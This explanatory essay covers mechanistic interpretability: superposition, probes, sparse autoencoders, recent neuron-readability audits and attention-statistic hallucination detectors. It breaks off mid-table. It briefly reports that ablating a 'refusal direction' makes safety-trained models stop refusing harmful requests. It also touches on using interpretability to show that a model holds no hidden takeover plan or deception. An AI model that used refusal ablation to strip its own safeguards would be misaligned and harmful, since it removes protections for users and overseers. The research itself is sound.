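# Reducing a language model's internal activations to a few stable, readable features

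## The signals inside a model and why they are hard to read

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. To get these probabilities, the network computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can print them all, but hardly any has an obvious meaning by itself. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers do. Much of this work amounts to looking for a compressed summary of the activations, made up of features. A feature is one number that ideally has a meaning a person can state.

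### What happens to one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) follows a single token through one. The model looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers. This is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that the token keeps throughout the network. The network is a stack of layers, each of which reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared channel through which components in distant layers affect one another.

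Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from token to token. To update token $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ from that token's stream, and a key vector $k_j$ from the stream of each token $j$ up to and including $i$. It compares the query with every key and turns the results into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The head then copies information from those tokens into the stream of token $i$, in proportion to their weights. In "Maria lost her keys", a head at "her" might put 0.8 of its weight on "Maria" and copy information about Maria into the stream of "her".

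The rest of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function to get the activation of one neuron. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which the MLP scales by the neuron's activation and adds to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into a score for every vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

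*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that because each component adds its output to a running total, the score of a candidate next token is also a sum. It has one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. A researcher can therefore compute how much any component contributed directly to that score, but this does not show what the component responded to or why.

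### How many signals there are

Qwen3-8B is a mid-sized open model from Alibaba's Qwen team. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,152 heads in total. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the same team's later release of interpretability tools, gives the width of the residual stream as 4,096 numbers. Recording the stream once after every layer therefore produces 36 × 4,096 = 147,456 numbers per token, or about 590 million for a 4,000-token prompt. The activations of the MLP neurons add to that total.

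Attention weights are a bigger problem, because each head has one for every pair of tokens, so their number grows with the square of the text's length. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the weights for a layer with 32 heads take up about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000. At 4,000 tokens, the weights for all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would take up roughly 36 gigabytes. Modern software saves this memory by computing attention in small tiles and never storing the full table, so most of the weights are discarded before anyone can inspect them.

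### Too many, and tangled

Even 147,456 numbers would be manageable if each had its own fixed meaning, because someone could compile a catalogue of the meanings for others to search.

The catalogue fails because meanings are not stored in single neurons. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 fires for both cats and chairs, so a person who watches only that neuron can't tell which one it represents at any moment. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

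Neurons are more likely to be individually meaningful than most other units. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors features that align with single neurons. Yet they report that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to apparently unrelated inputs. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Studying larger units does not solve the problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that attention heads are also polysemantic and that some representations may span several layers.

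This is why throwing signals away does not help much by itself. A hundred neurons picked at random are each as hard to interpret as they were in the full set.

### Reading directions

Much of the field has therefore moved from single units to directions. An activation vector with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. Suppose, to borrow another three-neuron example from Astral Codex Ten, that the activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] over many texts about cats. Dividing by the vector's length, 0.873, gives a "cat direction" $u$ = [0.916, 0, 0.401]. Now a new text produces the activation $x$ = [0.4, 0.9, 0.2]. Its projection onto $u$ is the dot product:

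0.4 × 0.916 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.401 = 0.447

The projection reduces three numbers to one. Cosine similarity also divides the projection by the length of $x$, which gives 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. Doubling $x$ would double the projection but leave the cosine unchanged, so the projection measures how much of the direction is present, and the cosine measures how closely the whole vector lines up with it. Researchers usually subtract the average over other texts before they fix the direction, because otherwise the direction would mostly reflect what all texts have in common.

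Whether concepts correspond to directions is an open question, and it may well be that only some do. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this linear representation hypothesis, that some concepts correspond to directions, from a strong version, that all concepts do. The weak version has a good deal of support, but the strong version is false for at least some models.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without a concept chosen in advance. It finds the axis along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular axis with the most remaining variation, and so on. Suppose two neurons take the values (2, 4), (4, 2), (6, 8) and (8, 6) on four tokens. Subtracting the average, (5, 5), leaves (−3, −1), (−1, −3), (1, 3) and (3, 1). The squares of these numbers add up to 40, with 20 from each neuron. Along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the tokens project to −2.83,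 −2.83, 2.83 and 2.83, whose squares add up to 32. That single number per token keeps 80% of the variation, compared with 50% for either neuron alone.

The other 20% lies along (1, −1)/√2, the difference between the two neurons. If the next layer uses only that difference, the 80% summary omits everything that layer uses. PCA also cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, but under superposition there are more features than dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues give this as a main reason why PCA has become less popular in work on language models.

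### Probes and how to score them

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects activations on labeled examples, such as true and false statements, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot x + b$ is high for the true ones. The vector $w$ is again a direction. The researcher then tests how well the probe does on statements not used in the fitting.

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing which words belong to which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts. To check for this, researchers use a control task, in which they give each word a random label and train a second probe to predict those labels. In a hypothetical case where the first probe is 95% accurate and the second is 90% accurate, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the activations encode the concept.

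Two common scores for detectors are AUROC and F1. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. With positives at 0.9 and 0.4, and negatives at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. F1 requires a threshold above which the detector flags a case. If 20 of 100 answers contain an invented fact, and a detector flags 25 answers, 15 of them correctly, then 60% of its flags are right and it catches 75% of the bad answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of those two percentages, 0.67.

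Neither score shows where the signal came from. Volodichev and colleagues ran a simple word-frequency classifier on HaluBench, a test set for detecting answers that their source text does not support. The classifier was given only the answer, without the source text or any activations, and still reached an AUROC of 0.84. They then filtered the data before using it. An activation-based detector that scored 0.84 on the unfiltered set would have shown nothing about the inside of a model.

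### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers alter the activation along that direction, let the model continue from the altered vector, and compare the outputs. One method, ablation, removes the direction from the activation: $x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$. In the cat example this turns [0.4, 0.9, 0.2] into about [−0.01, 0.9, 0.02], whose projection onto $u$ is zero. Ferrando and colleagues report that removing one "refusal direction" from every component's output makes safety-trained models stop refusing harmful requests. For a whole component, such as a head, researchers commonly set its output to zero or replace it with its average over other inputs. Zeroing can push the model into a state that never occurs naturally, which makes the resulting damage hard to interpret.

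Steering adds a direction to the activation: $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the direction. When a model's reply to an English prompt drifted into Chinese, the Qwen team found a strongly active Chinese-language feature and suppressed it, and the reply came out in English. This is a single case, so it illustrates steering more than it measures how well steering works.

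An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because the same information may survive elsewhere in the vector. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers removed the directions that encode the language from activations for maths problems in several languages. The original probe's accuracy fell almost to chance, but a new probe trained on the altered activations still identified the language nearly every time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends, for this reason, fitting a new probe after every ablation before interpreting the result. In the models tested there, erasing a whole subspace did defeat every linear probe, and by that measure the models did rely on the readable information. Some "present but unused" findings may therefore result more from an incomplete ablation than from the model itself.

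### Selecting, combining, re-expressing

Selection is one of broadly three ways to reduce 147,456 numbers to a shorter list. A researcher keeps a few neurons, or a few statistics of a few attention heads, and ignores the rest. Each feature then has an exact location in the network, but any signals mixed together at that location stay mixed in the feature.

Combining methods, such as PCA, probes and averaged differences, build new axes out of many units. A single axis can represent a concept spread across thousands of neurons. But probes and averaged differences require researchers to choose the concept in advance, and PCA assumes that the directions with the most variance are the most important.

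The remaining option is to re-express the activation with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds it from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For each layer of Qwen3-8B, Qwen-Scope has a dictionary of about 64,000 features, sixteen times the width of the stream, and only 50 or 100 of them can be active on any token. Over 36 layers, that is still more than two million features to label and at least 1,800 active slots per token.

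### Four tests for a summary

A feature is *readable* if a person can state its meaning and use that statement to predict when the feature will be active. The prediction matters because people are good at finding meaning in anything. Sharkey and colleagues note that the usual method, looking at the texts that activate a direction most strongly, yields plausible explanations even for arbitrary directions. They also cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators' labels were readable but not stable, since the same direction was given very different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the example texts.

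Whether a feature is stable depends on what changes. It may reappear when the data sample changes but disappear when someone repeats the training run with a different random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. Performance is a poor guide to stability. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary for Qwen3-8B trained on a hundredth of the data scores 0.984 on a measure of how well the model still predicts text from the rebuilt activations, compared with 0.989 for the full amount. According to the paper's subtitle, such functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, so a dictionary can be useful even if another training run would produce different features.

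A summary is *faithful* if it reflects what the model uses in its computation. To test this, researchers intervene on the model's activations. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes can read the nesting depth, even on kinds of strings absent from training, so the feature is readable and stable across data. Yet ablating the probe's directions has almost no effect on behaviour, though this is weaker evidence if a fresh probe could still find the depth afterwards. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds the reverse in image models that count objects, where some middle-layer activations influence the answer even though probes read the count from them poorly.

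*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that looking for explanations that hold up under variation should help researchers find faithful ones. This seems right, because an explanation that changes with every dataset is unlikely to describe a fixed mechanism. But the bracket models are a reason to treat it only as a rule of thumb.

Finally, a summary is *useful* if it does a job, such as catching false answers, at least as well as the alternatives. It can be useful without being faithful. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) breaks down a probe that detects truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, into sparse features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equally large set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped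 1%. The probe therefore works partly by using features that the model barely relies on.

How bad this is depends on the purpose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, says an explanation must be faithful, but that a faithful one can still be too large for anybody to understand. Sharkey and colleagues are more lenient about detectors, which they say may rely on a mere correlation if it holds in the cases where people will use them. They require stronger evidence that a method is useful, namely a fair comparison with competing methods on real tasks that aren't cherry-picked. Such comparisons were still uncommon when they wrote, and the interpretability tools that had gone through them had not proved consistently useful.

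## How readable single neurons are without compression

The case for compressing activations rests on the claim that nobody can read a network one neuron at a time. One of the best-known pieces of evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from Google, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, who described it in *Zoom In* (2020), saw nothing that the two had in common, and the neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity.

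Neurons in language models looked no more readable. In 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project to automatically label all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation marked on every token, and generated a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score was essentially the correlation between the estimated and real activations. For 5,203 neurons (1.7%), the explanation accounted for more than half of the variance, which requires a correlation of about 0.7.

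This test is demanding because a neuron can fail it even when a person could easily state both of its meanings. Suppose a neuron fires equally on two tokens out of eight, the name of a month and the name of a tool, and does not fire on the other six. An explanation that mentions only months predicts the first firing and misses the second. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.65, which accounts for 43% of the variance, so the neuron fails. A low score can also mean that GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation, or that it predicted the activations badly from a good one.

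Human raters had little more success. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) rated the neurons of a one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. According to Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition became the leading explanation for these results. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks small enough to understand completely. Such a network receives a list of feature values $x$, squeezes them into a smaller number of dimensions with a matrix $W$, and then tries to recover the original list:

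$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $b$ is a list of constants. Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores one feature.

A network with two neurons can store three features as the unit vectors $v_1$ = (1, 0), $v_2$ = (−0.5, 0.87) and $v_3$ = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −0.5. To decode an activation, the network projects it onto each vector and sets negative results to zero (the constants in $b$ are zero here).

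| Active features | Activation | Projections onto the three arrows | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the network's output is exactly right, because the interference between the arrows is negative and ReLU removes it. With two, the network recovers each at half its true strength. With all three, the arrows cancel, so the output is the same as for an empty input.

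How well the trick works therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is active half the time, independently of the others, then at least two are active in 57% of the cases where any are active. If each is active 1% of the time, the figure falls to 1%. Features that are rarely active are called sparse. Most of what a language model can represent is probably sparse, since a token rarely involves several unrelated topics, such as tax law and Portuguese grammar, at once. Spaces with thousands of dimensions also have room for far more arrows that are almost perpendicular, so the interference between any two can be much weaker than in the plane.

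The first of the two neurons has the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, so it reacts to all three. Someone who watched only that neuron would find it polysemantic.

*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that trained toy networks arrange features in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, and that they switch into superposition abruptly, as in a phase change. Neurons with a single meaning can also form in these networks. But Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of these findings carry over to real networks.

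The inference from polysemantic neurons back to superposition is weaker still. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. The reverse doesn't follow. Two features stored along the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 make both neurons respond to both features, yet there are only as many features as neurons, and turning the axes by 45 degrees separates them perfectly. Computation can have the same effect. A network can multiply $x$ by $y$ by using the identity

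$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

A neuron that computes the first square fires when either quantity is large, so a researcher who varied one quantity at a time would see two seemingly unrelated triggers. It is also possible that the neuron has one meaning that the researcher hasn't thought of.

### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata now thinks that he and his co-authors made this last mistake. In an essay he published on 15 October 2026 as a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, he offers a simpler reading, that the InceptionV1 neuron detects V shapes, such as those in a cat's face or the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that the neuron also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may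 not be so opaque after all*, it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

The dobermann matters more than the flames because "animal faces and vehicles" would have predicted a response to it, while "V shapes" predicts none. The new description therefore makes a prediction that could have failed. It may still be incomplete, because the original account, as quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, also listed cat legs, which are a less obvious fit. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a revision of 30 October in which Cammarata made clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

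For most of the remaining cases he proposes a mechanism called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and during training adds others related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last patterns look unrelated unless you know about "diy". In superposition, the network would instead put unrelated patterns in the same neuron because they seldom occur at the same time, so the groupings would be nearly arbitrary.

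Cammarata came across a neuron in a large language model whose triggers looked arbitrarily mixed but all had to do with "pr", according to a story quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The neuron fired mostly on "pr" itself, but also on encoded web addresses that contained "pr" words when decoded, and on some Bengali text related to "pr". This is better evidence than the "do it yourself" chain because anyone can decode the same addresses and check.

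The essay also revisits the original case for superposition in InceptionV1. *Zoom In* had presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

He then retrained the model with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars, while the larger networks had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This doesn't fit the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts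 when they run out of room, which predicts that the small networks would do so most.

This is probably his best evidence, at least for image models, because it tests a point on which the two explanations disagree. It isn't decisive, because a toy network with too little room for all its features can also drop the less important ones instead of packing them in, and a small image model might do the same.

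### What the percentages count

For language models, the essay relies on audits. The Hindustan Times article reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools, drew a random sample of 500 neurons, and judged that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error for 500 neurons is about four percentage points either way, so nearly all of the uncertainty is about whether the neurons were judged correctly.

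The figures are higher for Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer open model, but the audit counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two numbers, so its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each pole may have its own meaning. In GPT-2 XL, the nonlinear function cuts off nearly everything below zero. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting by pole raises the figures somewhat, because a neuron that stood for cats at one end and taxes at the other would count as two poles with one job each.

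The difference between the old 1.7% and the new 90% can't simply be read as progress. Mowshowitz, who thinks highly of the work, points out that the comparison is not like-for-like. Both the models and the units differ. Even the two results for GPT-2 XL, 1.7% and 70%, measure different things. The older study tested whether a short explanation predicts the neuron's activation token by token, and the newer one tested whether its activations have one main theme. A neuron can easily pass the second test and fail the first, for example if its theme is clear but nobody can explain why its activation is 3 on one token and 9 on another.

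Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the second test itself. IBTimes UK reports that he finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Cammarata concedes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He kept the percentages because early readers felt lost without a rough number, but he advises against relying on them. He thinks it matters more whether related idioms in two languages share a neuron for a reason than whether they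 count as one meaning or two. In the sets he has examined more closely, about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures if one considers only strong activations, though he notes that these samples are small.

He also blames some apparent mixing on the tools. The Titanic neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions until he noticed that it often fired just before the word "boat". The software had analyzed only the preceding text.

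After this reply, the disagreement is about what counts as "related", and Nanda's concern is reasonable because a clever observer can find a link between almost any two things. In a convincing audit, the same judges would also see random bundles of texts, without being told which bundles were random, and the auditors would count how often the judges found a common theme in those.

Nanda's other objection would hold even if every label were right. He argues in the Hindustan Times article that knowing only part of what a neuron does makes it hard to guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. This wouldn't matter for many purposes, but it matters a great deal for showing that a model has no dangerous plan, because the plan could involve an unexamined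 combination of neurons or the few percent that nobody understands. In a network the size of GPT-2 XL, 3% would be over 9,000 neurons.

In the essay, Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, where each solved word limits the possible answers to its neighbours. He suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for something like deception, which probably consists of smaller parts that nobody would know to look for in advance. He calls the most hopeful version of this, in which neurons turn out to be most of what the field needs, highly speculative. His reply to Nanda is a forecast, and nobody has yet mapped enough of a network to test it.

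### Three follow-ups

The essay promised a technical companion paper, which appeared on 10 November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Cammarata, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. The researchers trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron each time it fires and which later ones use its output, then group the firings that work in the same way into "modes". This avoids part of the dispute over what counts as related, because they don't have to judge whether the texts that activate a neuron resemble one another. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for far more of the neuron's effect than the others. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

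They also tested how much the weak activations matter. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations on each pass through the model raised its loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%. This small increase gives some support to Cammarata's focus on strong activations, but the weak ones may still matter to a safety argument that has to cover rare cases.

Next, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Comparing against random text is an easy test, though. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand and the judge errs 5% of the time in both directions, the neuron will have fired in only about 2% of the passages the judge flags.

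In a second, harder test of the descriptions, the researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, then replaced its activations with ones a model had simulated from the description alone. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The 2023 study used a similar test to check its scoring, but its 1.7% figure comes from its main score, which measured whether simulated and real activations rise and fall together. The replacement test shows whether the description captures what the rest of the network relies on, so it gives evidence about faithfulness as well as readability. A figure for GPT-2 XL on the old score would still help, because it would show how much of the gap between 1.7% and 70% comes from better explanations.

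Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship program, reached a result compatible with Goodfire's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what each neuron contributes rather than what makes it fire. An MLP neuron may fire for many reasons, but its output vector stays the same. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", once for the tool John the Ripper and once for the evangelist, although it looks uninterpretable from its inputs alone. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time.

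Like the 1.7%, that number isn't comparable with Cammarata's 90%. But it suggests that researchers labeled some neurons "polysemantic" because they looked only at what activates those neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons come with the model and need no training data, so a slightly worse detector could be a reasonable trade for some purposes.

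### Fewer tangles, as many signals

Even if the audits are correct, superposition may occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 XL, for example, 307,200 neurons add their vectors to a stream with only 1,600 entries over the course of the network. At most 1,600 of those vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so the rest must overlap with others. This is an argument about capacity, and Linsefors presents her conclusion as a current belief. If she is right, a researcher could read the neurons directly but would still need another method for the stream.

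The audits would change the first step of the work, because a researcher who could trust single neurons would not need to train a second network to untangle them, or worry about what that network had added or left out. Researchers would then apply automated scoring, which they now also use on sparse features, directly to the model's own neurons.

Even if single neurons were readable, the number of signals would stay the same. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, even though most of those neurons stand for something related to the fact. If GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, could do without the weakest 92.2% of its activations, about 24,000 neurons would still be active for every token, each perhaps with a clear label. The sparse dictionaries for the larger Qwen3-8B leave as few as 1,800 active features per token.

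## Attention heads reduced to seven numbers

Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, and researchers can measure a head without first deciding what it means. At each token, a head's weights are positive and add up to 1, so researchers can summarize them with ordinary statistics, such as the size of the largest weight, how evenly the rest are spread, and how much falls on one part of the text. Several detectors use such statistics to find hallucinations, which here are claims in an answer that the supplied text does not support, even if they are true.

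Volodichev and colleagues reduce each answer to seven of these statistics and compare the result with summaries that are harder to read. They run a Qwen3 model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters over the source text, the question and the finished answer, then use a linear classifier on the statistics to determine whether to flag the answer. The answer can come from a different model, so the method also works for closed models whose activations outsiders can't record. But the statistics describe how Qwen3 processes the answer, so they can't explain why the other model made something up.

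### One row of weights

Suppose the supplied text is "Bridge 503 metres" and the answer so far is "It spans". A start token comes before everything else. At "spans", one head has these weights:

| Start token | Bridge | 503 | metres | It | spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The maximum weight is 0.50. The *lookback ratio* compares the average weight on a token before the answer with the average weight on an answer token. The four earlier tokens share 0.90 and the two answer tokens share 0.10, so the averages are 0.225 and 0.05:

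$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{0.225}{0.225 + 0.05} = 0.82$$

*Entropy* measures how evenly the head spreads its weight. It is $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is the weight on token $j$, and equals 1.37 here. Six equal weights would give $\ln 6$ = 1.79, so the normalized entropy is 1.37/1.79 = 0.77. *Effective support*, $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, measures much the same thing in tokens. Here it is 1/0.330 = 3.03, so the head is about as concentrated as one that divides its weight equally among three tokens.

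Only some of these measures depend on where the weight falls. If the weights on "503" and "It" changed places, the maximum, the entropy and the effective support would stay the same, but the lookback ratio would fall to 0.55 because more of the weight would be on the answer.

The 0.50 on the start token is typical. Many heads put a large share of their weight on a token with little meaning, often the first one. Researchers call such a token an attention sink and measure it by averaging the weight it receives across many rows. If the start token gets 0.62, 0.50 and 0.38 from the three tokens of an answer, its sink value is 0.50. Only the second and third answer tokens can attend to the second, so its sink value is the average of two weights. If those are 0.04 and 0.20, the value is 0.12.

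The lookback ratio comes from Lookback Lens, a detector that Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues published in 2024. They assumed that a model pays less attention to the source and more to its own previous words when it is making something up, and they trained a linear classifier on the ratios of all heads. Papers differ in which share they put in the numerator. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) uses the answer's share, so the row above would score 0.18 instead of 0.82.

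A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large influence. The head multiplies each weight by the token's value vector, which holds the information to copy. A weight of 0.50 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.05 to the output, while a weight of 0.25 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.5. Start tokens tend to have short value vectors, so a head that puts half its weight there may copy very little. Binkowski and colleagues found that their sink-based classifier relies most on layers where the heads' outputs also differ in length between hallucinated and correct answers. This pattern doesn't hold in some layers, and they stress that it is only a correlation.

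### Computing statistics without keeping the weights

Fast attention software never stores the full table of weights, so Volodichev and colleagues update the statistics as the software processes the text tile by tile.

For each token, the software already keeps the largest score so far, $m$, and a running sum $\ell = \sum_j e^{s_j - m}$, where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ before the softmax. Computing the effective support takes one more running sum, $A = \sum_j e^{2(s_j - m)}$. When a new tile contains a larger score, the software rescales both sums. At the end of the row, the effective support is $\ell^2/A$. Entropy and the lookback ratio need similar sums, and the maximum weight is $1/\ell$.

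Sink values take longer to compute because they add up weights from different rows, and the program can't determine the true size of any weight until it has finished that weight's row. It therefore has to calculate every score for the answer's tokens a second time. In one attention layer, the row statistics alone add 1–30% to the computing time, and the row statistics and sink values together add 16–87%.

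Attention is only part of the computation in a complete pass through Qwen3-8B. Collecting everything from every head makes the pass take 16% longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer at 35,000. For each answer token, the program stores five numbers per head, a total of 5,760 numbers. These take up 22.5 kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for the full weights.

### Choosing what to keep

Even so, 5,760 numbers for every token is hardly a short summary. One way to shorten it is to let a classifier discard features as it learns. Logistic regression normally chooses coefficients $\beta_i$ that fit the labels as well as possible. L1 regularization adds a cost for every nonzero coefficient:

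$$\text{minimize} \quad \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

A feature keeps a nonzero coefficient only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty on that coefficient, so most coefficients end up at exactly zero. Binkowski and colleagues trained a classifier with this penalty on the largest sink values of every head. For Llama3.2-3B, the classifier kept 38 of 6,720 features on a set of grade-school maths problems and 204 on a set of general-knowledge questions. The most they report is 510 of 12,800, for the larger Mistral-Nemo.

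They used the penalty only to analyze the signal. Their detector, SinkProbe, keeps all the features and had the best AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. In 21 of those 23, it beat the next-best method by less than 2%.

The short lists are readable in one sense, because each entry names a head and the rank of a sink, but they may not be stable. When two heads carry nearly the same signal, the penalty can keep either and drop the other, and another sample of data could reverse the choice. Binkowski and colleagues also tried a different measure of importance, SHAP, which spread the credit over more features, although the top ones were largely the same.

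Volodichev and colleagues select induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If "Maria Lopez" appears early on and "Maria" comes up again, an induction head at the second "Maria" attends to "Lopez". To find these heads, the researchers feed the model 64 random tokens twice in a row and measure how much attention each head puts on the token it would need to copy. This test requires no hallucination labels. Supported answers often repeat wording from the source, so induction heads are reasonable candidates for detecting hallucinations.

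They average each statistic over the top 1 to 32 heads in this ranking, choosing the number of heads that works best on validation data. On HaluBench, a single head worked best for all four model sizes, so every number in that summary comes from one head.

The next step is to shorten the list of statistics. Five of them have a value for each answer token: maximum weight, effective support, normalized entropy, lookback ratio and the weight on the previous token. The researchers record the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each over the answer, which makes 20 candidates. The average weight on the first token and the average logarithm of each token's weight on itself bring the total to 22. Recursive feature elimination then removes one candidate at a time and compares the shorter lists by AUROC. This left seven:

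| Statistic | Versions kept | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
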